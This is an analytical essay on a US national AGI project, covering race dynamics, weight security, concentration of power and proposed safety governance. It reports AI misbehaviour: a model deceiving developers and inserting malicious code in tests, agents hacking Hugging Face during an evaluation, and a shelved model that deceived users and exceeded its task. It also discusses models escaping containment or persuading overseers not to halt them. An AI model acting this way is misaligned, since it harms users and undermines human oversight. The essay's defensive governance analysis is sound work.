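The Manhattan Project comparison can mislead even when nobody proposes a crash programme. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the harm follows directly. The head of an AI company can also make a momentous decision almost alone, by releasing a model, but the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful as a warning against giving individuals so much power, but less useful for understanding a technology that millions of people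 can use and improve.

What kind of project makes sense depends partly on who buys the product. The U.S. government was the only buyer of American atomic bombs, so it could keep them all under its control. AI companies earn their money by selling access to their models, and they need that money to build the next ones. Aschenbrenner replies that military projects often produce civilian benefits later, as when Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But with AI, the civilian products came first, so a government would have to withdraw or restrict services that people and businesses already depend on.

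The comparison is more persuasive on security and command. If AI could give a country a decisive military advantage, few people would want a company's chief executive to control it without supervision, or to protect it with ordinary corporate security. Governments have decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and controlling who can order their use. Aschenbrenner thinks these concerns alone will force the state to step in, though he is not confident that it would handle the safety problems competently.

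A huge programme can also begin slowly, as the Manhattan Project did. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. In 1941, American officials spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Someone who looked at the U.S. budget in 1940 might have wrongly concluded that no such project was coming.

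An AGI project could begin even less visibly, because no president would need to found a new organisation. The government could gradually add classified contracts, place security officers in companies and require its approval before they release models. Aschenbrenner says his own version would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. Officials might end up with much of the control they had in 1945, while the companies kept their names and shareholders and paid most of the costs.

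## Would a national AGI project make catastrophe more or less likely?

A national AGI project would probably make catastrophe more likely if its main purpose were to beat China. China would have a reason to hurry or even attack, and the project's leaders would find it hard to slow down for safety. A project that mainly protected and supervised existing companies could reduce some dangers, especially theft, but the government could do much of this without merging the companies. Nobody has run such a project, so these judgments rest on reasoning and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

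Without a national project, several American companies would keep competing to build AGI under fairly loose supervision, which has dangers of its own.

### Protection against theft

Advocates of a national project worry a great deal about spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes a scenario that security professionals considered a real possibility, in which an American company comes close to building superintelligence, Chinese agents copy its work and sabotage the rest, and Chinese companies finish building it. One researcher described a running joke at work that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Anonymous interviews are hard to check, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the RAND Corporation also found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

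It is less clear that one project would be harder to steal from than several companies. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could use the government's best protection. But it might also employ more people in more buildings, and such a valuable target would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Merging might therefore do more to keep the technology from criminals and small states than from China, which is capable of sustained attacks and would have a stronger motive to attack. Forethought's researchers, who are not security experts, see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies at once.

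The risk of theft is thus a better argument for government help with security than for a single project. Even the government would find it difficult to prevent theft, because American data centres depend on Chinese-made components. Moving their production to the United States would take years, so a project built in a hurry might install components that had been altered for spying.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that even perfect security could be dangerous, because China may decide to use force if it cannot steal the project's results. If it can steal them, it will keep pace and the United States will gain little from the project.

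### Fewer domestic competitors

Merging the companies would remove the commercial pressure to cut testing short, which may be the most important pressure to remove. At the Federation of American Scientists meeting on AGI, several speakers thought that competition between companies drove the pace of development more than competition between governments did.

However, the merger would have to be complete, because if OpenAI and Google kept training their own models, the project would just be one more competitor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to control the supply of computing power and prevent large training runs elsewhere. Whether he could do this without the support of Congress or the courts is disputed.

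Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce haste much. Regulation could slow down separate companies, and teams inside a single project might still compete. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. But this works only if customers and regulators can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and writing good rules for such a new technology is hard. The federal government still relied largely on voluntary commitments in late 2026, which makes the case for a merger somewhat stronger than it would be under firm regulation.

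### A lead that could be spent on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead over China would give the United States time to make AI safe. An American project that was 18 months ahead could spend a year on testing and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) and still finish first. The United States could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

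This plan requires a long lead. Pooling all the American companies' chips might create one, but Forethought gives several reasons why it might not. A larger organisation would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own companies or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Lawfare that nobody could assume either country would have a substantial lead.

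The United States would also have to be willing to give up part of its lead. If Congress had paid for a race against China, a president who paused it would have to explain letting China catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

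Katzke and Futerman show why such a gamble could look rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they don't build one, they see a 20 percent chance that China will, which they consider just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. But the example assumes the 20 percent is fixed. If American restraint, backed by inspections, could bring it below 10 percent, the same government would prefer to wait.

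Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung replied to Aschenbrenner in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on alignment, since it has shown little interest in the problem. That may be a little harsh, given the safety commitments the White House obtained from companies in September. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States finish, and then either to accept American rules or to lose a conflict without inflicting more damage than Americans would tolerate.

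Finally, a year might not be enough to solve alignment, because nobody knows how hard it is. AI that gave its owner a sudden military advantage would probably have to improve very fast. Katzke and Futerman think methods for controlling AI would be most likely to fail then, because researchers would have little time to adapt them to each more powerful system.

### Public authority and concentrated power

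An elected government has a better claim than company executives to control such a powerful technology. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, proposes something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked. It concedes that traditional checks and balances were not designed for so much power.

Katzke and Futerman think this concession undermines the whole project. If superintelligence could defeat a foreign army, the few people who controlled it could also overpower their own country's institutions and end the democracy that the project was meant to protect from China. Today, a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey him. If AI systems could do their work, he might need only those systems to obey him, unless the developers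 had designed them to refuse illegal orders.

Using AI to seize power would be harder with several companies than with a single project, according to Forethought, because each company would employ experts able to notice and expose wrongdoing by the others. They might discover, for example, that someone had trained a rival's AI to be secretly loyal to one person. Competition also forces companies to sell their best models, which gives other people access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its most advanced systems to itself and would work closely with the White House. Congress could require it to share its models and limit what it may do, but a later government could reverse those rules more easily than it could abolish several established competitors.

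Power could also become concentrated without a national project. If one company automated AI research, it might pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks the government could prevent it, for instance by making the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much computing power as its best one. A government can impose such a rule more credibly on a company than on its own project.

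Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the risk of a coup or permanent dictatorship. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who thought that loss of control was much more likely, and that one project would be more careful than five companies, could accept most of their analysis and reach the opposite conclusion. Forethought's researchers expect how well a project is run to matter more than the number of projects.

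### Provoking a rival

Unlike Nazi Germany, which could not have bombed Los Alamos, China could attack an American data centre. Whether it would depends on what its leaders believed about superintelligence.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and apply them to China. If the assumptions hold, the Chinese government would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited.

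The United States could avoid this danger if China had not realised how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but China would probably notice. China might also hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be very close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety.

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose an American Manhattan Project, because it assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority without trying to stop the project. They expect states to deter one another from pursuing superintelligence, in an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country that tried to build it could expect sabotage, then cyberattacks and, if those failed, physical strikes on its data centres.

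Critics doubt that MAIM would be effective or safe. One reader of Hendrycks's online summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, objected that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than a few weeks and that there are dozens of large data centre sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

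Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many officials would dismiss it as science fiction. Going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing would be an extraordinary decision. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed, and an AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries regularly turned to military force when they were falling behind. The game gives some idea of what could happen, but its players did not face the consequences of a real war.

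Superintelligence might also fail to deliver such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason for a crash programme. Advocates of racing who justify the project by the decisive advantage it would bring must also account for that advantage when considering how China would react.

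China might respond by starting its own project, which is more likely than war and is what the security dilemma would predict. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an all-out race has begun, partly because the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. An American project could therefore start the race it was meant to win. This seems a more serious objection than the danger of a surprise attack, because a race requires only ordinary mutual suspicion.

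### Secrecy and a single point of failure

Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. The physicists correctly calculated that it could not happen, but hardly anyone outside the project knew about the question or checked the answer.

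Errors in AI would be harder to rule out by calculation. In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, each published an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards their training taught them to seek. A classified project might keep such an incident secret to avoid embarrassment or hide its abilities from China. Other developers could then make the same mistake, and voters would not know anything had gone wrong.

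Some secrecy is necessary, because an open project would give away dangerous methods. But companies, unlike a classified national project, can usually let outsiders test a model without an intelligence agency's approval, and their employees do not generally risk prison for talking to a journalist.

A single project would also make a country more vulnerable to one attack or mistake. A successful attack could destroy most of its best AI, and a mistaken theory of alignment could affect every advanced model. If five companies worked separately, researchers at one might notice a flaw that those at another had missed.

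On the other hand, each company is another place where a catastrophe could start. Suppose five companies each independently build a superintelligence, and each has a 5 percent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. In a version of this problem that Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse," several groups can take a dangerous step, and the least cautious one decides the outcome.

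A single project would mean fewer gambles, but each might be more dangerous. A hurried project with a 30 percent chance of disaster would be worse than the five careful companies. One of the five might also find a reliable alignment method and share it with the others. The case for a single project therefore depends on it being substantially more careful than the companies, which is hard to expect of a programme designed to win a race.

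### An illustrative race between two countries

A simple model shows when two governments would choose to hurry. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

In a simple model, two countries are trying to build superintelligence, and each can be careful or hasty. For either country, winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by the rival is worth *v*, and disaster is worth 0. A careful winner causes disaster 5 percent of the time and a hasty winner 30 percent. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins 90 percent of the time.

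The value of a country's choice is its chance of winning times its chance of avoiding disaster, plus *v* times the same product for its rival.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Calculation | *v* = 0.2 | *v* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 × *v* | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.95 × *v* | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70 × *v* | 0.221 | 0.473 |
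| Hasty | Hasty | 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.70 × *v* | 0.42 | 0.56 |

When *v* is 0.2, each country greatly fears a rival's victory. Hurrying then scores higher than being careful, whether the rival is careful (0.649 against 0.57) or hasty (0.42 against 0.221). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries hurry and get 0.42 each, although they would get 0.57 each if both were careful. The chance of disaster rises from 5 to 30 percent.

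Reassurance alone cannot solve this problem. An American president who was certain that China was being careful would still gain by hurrying. The two governments would have to change the incentives, for example with inspections and penalties that reduce the gain from hurrying.

When *v* is 0.6, losing is disappointing but tolerable. A country still does better to hurry if its rival is hurrying (0.56 against 0.473), but it now does better to be careful if its rival is being careful (0.76 against 0.687). This is a trust dilemma, in which both countries want to be careful and will hurry only if they think the other is hurrying, so credible reassurance can help a great deal.

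Care gains 0.073 if the rival is careful and loses 0.087 if the rival is hasty, so it is the better choice if the rival is more than about 54 percent likely to be careful.

Katzke and Futerman believe the real situation is a trust dilemma, because a race would be so dangerous even for the winner. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which contradicts their text and is presumably a mistake. With these two figures swapped, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. This fits their claim that inspections could be far from perfect, but the invented example above requires much more confidence. How good inspections need to be depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

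They also think inspectors would find it easier to detect a superintelligence project than to control military AI in general, because such a project would need the very largest data centres. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so inspections might work for only a limited time.

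In the example, a country does better to answer care with care when *v* is above about 0.41. Governments can influence *v*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" for democracies and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who took this as a description of American plans would put *v* close to zero. A credible promise that the loser would keep its independence and share the benefits of AI would raise *v*.

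The result also depends on how much haste improves a country's chance of winning. If a hasty country beat a careful rival only 70 percent of the time, haste against that rival would be worth 0.547 when *v* is 0.2, slightly less than the 0.57 from mutual care. Anything that made haste less useful could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

Better safety research could make catastrophe more likely if it encourages both countries to hurry. Rendall and colleagues hope that countries will collaborate on this research, so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it. Suppose it cut a hasty winner's chance of disaster from 30 to 15 percent. If both countries were going to hurry anyway, the danger would halve. But when *v* is 0.6, hurrying against a careful rival would now be worth 0.822, more than the 0.76 from mutual care. Both countries would then hurry,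 and the chance of disaster would rise from 5 to 15 percent. This is no reason to avoid safety research, since many methods would make careful developers safer too, but countries may also need to agree on pace.

### What the example leaves out

The largest omission may be how bad a disaster would be. Scoring it as 0 treats human extinction as no worse than gaining nothing from the race. If disaster is instead worth −1 and *v* is still 0.2, mutual care is worth 0.52 and lone haste only 0.374. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma, even though both countries still strongly prefer winning to losing.

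In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible model around how bad each country thinks a disaster would be. Each country can race, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its AI safe. They based the 15 percent partly on surveys of AI researchers. By their formulas, if two equally advanced countries are in a winner-takes-all race with fairly predictable results, each will join a pause when it considers disaster at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the figure falls to about 0.8. To pause while the other raced, a country would have to consider disaster almost nine times as bad as winning is good.

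They also consider the case where one country is ahead. The leader may then prefer to pause, while the country behind races because it sees its only chance to overtake. Reassuring the leader would not stop the other side. Each country might lead in some parts of AI and trail in others, which seriously complicates any hope of a single agreement that suits both.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would make a pause more attractive. Part of their evidence is President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Two of them have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence until it was safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote this study, *Against racing to AGI* and the reply to Aschenbrenner, so the three are not independent of one another.

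Both models assume that each government makes a single choice about whether to race. But each could watch the other and change course, and a country that lost could still build its own superintelligence later. Neither model includes theft or attacks on data centres. Governments would also have to guess the probabilities and might guess differently. If Chinese leaders thought that haste carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and American leaders thought the risk was 30 percent, the Americans might offer a pause that made no sense to the Chinese.

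Groups within a country also have different goals: companies want profits, and presidents want to win the next election. The example values winning safely at 1 no matter who controls the superintelligence. But a president who used it to escape the courts and the voters might count that as a complete success, while many citizens would be no better off than if their country had lost.

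## How could safety be built into a public-private AGI programme?

A government could make an AGI programme more careful by writing limits into the laws and contracts that create it, and by giving people outside the chain of command the power to enforce them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, offers a detailed plan for this, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but proposes seven features to reduce the danger if it does: a system for reporting problems, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, auditors and risk assessors, an office that studies rivals, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for using AI to do AI research.

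Her plan assumes the government directly controls a single project. Most of the features would also suit a looser partnership with companies, though the companies would have to give up decisions they now make themselves.

### Founding terms and budget

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to remain willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives. These aims would be hard to add later, because a director appointed to run the race that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed would fail at the job by pausing. Stopping could count as success if Congress instead told the director to protect the country from the dangers of advanced AI.

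The budget matters as much as the wording. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so she would fund a separate team for each. She would also pay a national laboratory, possibly Sandia in New Mexico, to develop ways to check whether a country is secretly training forbidden models. Without these, American leaders who wanted to stop could not tell whether China had stopped too. One idea is an AI chip that blocks forbidden computations, and its proponents think they could build a convincing prototype in about 18 months.

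A programme's leaders could easily promise money for safety research and later withdraw it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, and it dissolved the team less than a year later. Congress could make such a reversal harder by funding safety research separately and forbidding the programme's director to move the money.

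The office that studies rivals would probably sit in the Pentagon. It would be separate from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The office would also prepare for crises, such as a Chinese threat of war, the theft of a model or an attempted coup by people inside the project. But if both groups reported to a secretary of defence who wanted a race, the separation would not protect the analysts much.

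### Protecting the model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to prevent this in a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation. They identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. The first level stops only amateurs, the third deals with organised criminals or disloyal employees, and the fifth is for a developer that a foreign state has made a priority target, according to *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website.

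Nevo and colleagues found that companies may need government help to defend against such states. A government knows things about foreign hackers that it cannot publish, and it can vet staff and guard buildings in ways a company cannot. Even so, nobody can promise success. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the fifth level, describes protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

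Security staff from the government and the companies would probably run this together, and they would soon come into conflict with researchers. Strict rules slow experiments, so a director behind schedule would be tempted to grant exceptions. The draft standard tries to reduce this temptation by taking researchers' productivity into account.

A foreign agency that could not steal the model's weights might instead recruit someone who knew how to build the model. In a later report, RAND researchers point out that a project can keep its weights in one guarded place, but its technical insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

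### Tests before and during training

A model could become dangerous before it is finished, for instance by learning to break out of the computers on which it is being trained. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require technical teams to report on a model's abilities every quarter, whenever it showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set multiple. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. When she wrote, OpenAI tested its models each time this measure doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold.

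She would also divide development into stages. Before each one, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority accepted it. The last column lists dangers that an impatient project would be likely to face.

| Checkpoint | What the board would decide | How pressure could weaken the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | Whether the plan is safe enough to begin | The project may already have paid for the chips and electricity |
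| Before further training for particular skills | Whether the results so far justify continuing | Members may accept an incomplete case because the model seems to behave well |
| Before staff use the model | Which work it may do inside the project | The model may be the fastest way to catch up with a rival |
| Before the model gets new permissions | Which systems, data and computers it may reach | Many small permissions may add up to a large one that nobody considered |

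The model for this is nuclear safety. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. A country with 50 reactors that only just met the standard would expect one every 200 years. Engineers can estimate such figures because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable data. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A president who wanted to win a race would be more likely to weaken the rules than to pause.

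Tests can also mislead the board. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had said were real. These results would give the board good reason to worry, but the board would not know how often the model would do the same outside a test.

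### The Manhattan Project's fear of burning the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller first raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He suggested that the explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. In a later report, Teller and two other physicists compared the energy the reaction would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the loss was always larger, so the reaction would die out.

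Popular accounts often add that Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than three in a million. This number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote after interviewing Compton in 1959. Bethe rejected it in 1976, explaining that ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to calculate. Teller's report gives a margin of safety but no such figure, and it recommends further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence poor. So there is no good evidence that the project had a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

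Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the Manhattan Project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe would have disagreed, though the physicists did accept some chance that their calculation was wrong. The episode is encouraging because people in a secret wartime programme took a strange question seriously and answered it correctly. But they concluded that the project could go ahead, so nobody found out whether its leaders would have stopped if the answer had been different.

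### Internal use and release

A project might use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. The most tempting internal use is AI research, because each model could help to build the next. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the safety teams write a plan for this use and the board approve it. The plan would limit how much authority AI systems have and how much they speed up the research. If AI made research 30 times faster, human overseers might need at least 30 times as many hours to check it, which would raise 100 hours of review a week to at least 3,000.

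A speed limit would probably be the first rule abandoned in a race. Rivals could not easily see whether the project was following it, and leaders could raise it a little at a time. They could also let AI systems review one another's work. This would save money, but the reviews might fail if the systems shared the same faults.

OpenAI had to rethink its internal controls in 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded that isolated computers alone could not contain its most capable models, and paused their training and evaluation while it worked on safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and release. The company now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

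The hack was only one reason for slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, also cited early signs that the company's Astra model might reach a level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". By September OpenAI was convinced. *Path to Astra* defines "Critical" as being able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

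OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model this capable during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. This requirement resembles the checkpoints in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. However, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after adding safeguards, so the threshold did not work as a ban.

### Who could stop the work?

At Toyota, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord that stops the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse wants even junior technical staff to be able to halt a training run in much the same way. They would tell a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would have no contact with the model during their turn, so that it could not talk them out of stopping the run.

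Whoever asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it in writing. If the internal reviewers found the threat credible, they would take it to the board and a senior official within a few more hours. If the matter was still unresolved, only the board could restart the training or extend the pause. The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. But for security reasons the data centre would not be connected to outside networks, so the president could not stop the training remotely and would depend on the same designated person to do it.

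A spy or saboteur could abuse this power. She considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, but this might be too slow if a model were escaping. Short halts should cause little delay, since an hour is about 0.04 percent of a 100-day training run. The social consequences may be more serious, because someone who stops the country's most important project over a false alarm may not dare to do it again.

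Getting someone to order a shutdown and keep to it is harder than carrying it out. OpenAI can cut off the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

Hastings-Woodhouse would leave the longer pauses to a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would authorize the board by law to approve or forbid each larger training run and each important internal use. The board would judge only technical safety, because it would have too much power if it also set strategy. She bases the method of appointment partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members need Senate approval, with a limit on how many can come from one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's advice, so she uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the model for binding powers.

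The board's usefulness could depend on its voting rule. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority to continue the project, not to stop it. On a board of five, requiring four votes to continue would let two worried members stop the project, while requiring four votes to stop would let two impatient members keep it going.

A president could still try to replace the AGI board's members. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, before Hanson's term ended. A law could limit the president's power to dismiss board members, but the courts might not uphold the limit.

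### What the GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

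This is good evidence that a developer can refuse to release a model even when refusing loses it money. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that a stop rule would hold in a national project. OpenAI stopped one release and planned to build later versions on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision delayed its plans by weeks. A president might have to accept a delay of a year or more, and might believe that the country would lose a war as a result.

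The decision also depended on the judgment of a few people. An internal group at OpenAI recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, under the supervision of a board committee. Jackson thinks the company probably made the right choice but should not have been the one to make it. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. In a national AGI project, however, the government would be judging its own product, so the board's independence matters a great deal.

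OpenAI does not want to rely on each company stopping alone. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company said its earlier pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary. OpenAI wants developers to follow common rules and show that their safeguards are adequate before they cross each new threshold. It has not yet settled where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass. Anthropic has seen the same problem, and a 2024 version of its safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

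A single national project would remove this excuse at home, but its leaders could still use China as one.

### Independent reviewers

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two groups of reviewers inside the project. Auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Other experts would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and several steps ahead. These experts would not choose which models to build, since people who want a project to continue may underestimate its dangers. Even honest estimates could differ enormously, and impatient leaders could choose the lowest one.

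A special inspector general could lead the audits, as one did for American spending on rebuilding Afghanistan. But few people understand both AI and auditing, and a project that had hired most of the country's AI researchers would leave even fewer to review it. Reviewers would also need security clearances, which the government can revoke. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Donald Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

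OpenAI is trying out a version of independent review. In November 2026 it began giving four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) access to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers a secure workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. A classified project could copy much of this, but it would need a different rule for publication, perhaps giving reviewers the right to send secret findings directly to Congress.

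The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence makes outside review more common but gives the reviewers little power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed it in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls, audits and board supervision, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

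The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review the company's compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

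None of these deadlines requires a company to stop training or withhold a model if its auditor finds something dangerous. The Accord may therefore produce people who can recognise when stopping is necessary, but it leaves the decision to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the bargain as an instruction to "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, which could change this.

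### Staff who object

The first person to notice a problem may be a junior engineer with no access to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency warning system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The National Security Agency could run the AI version and hold regular drills.

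For less urgent disputes, she recommends a process like the NRC's, in which a panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. The employee could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having a colleague present the case. The project would then have to answer objections. In a small team, however, everyone might still guess who had objected.

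The law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer may be unable to prove that an AI system poses one until it is too late. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

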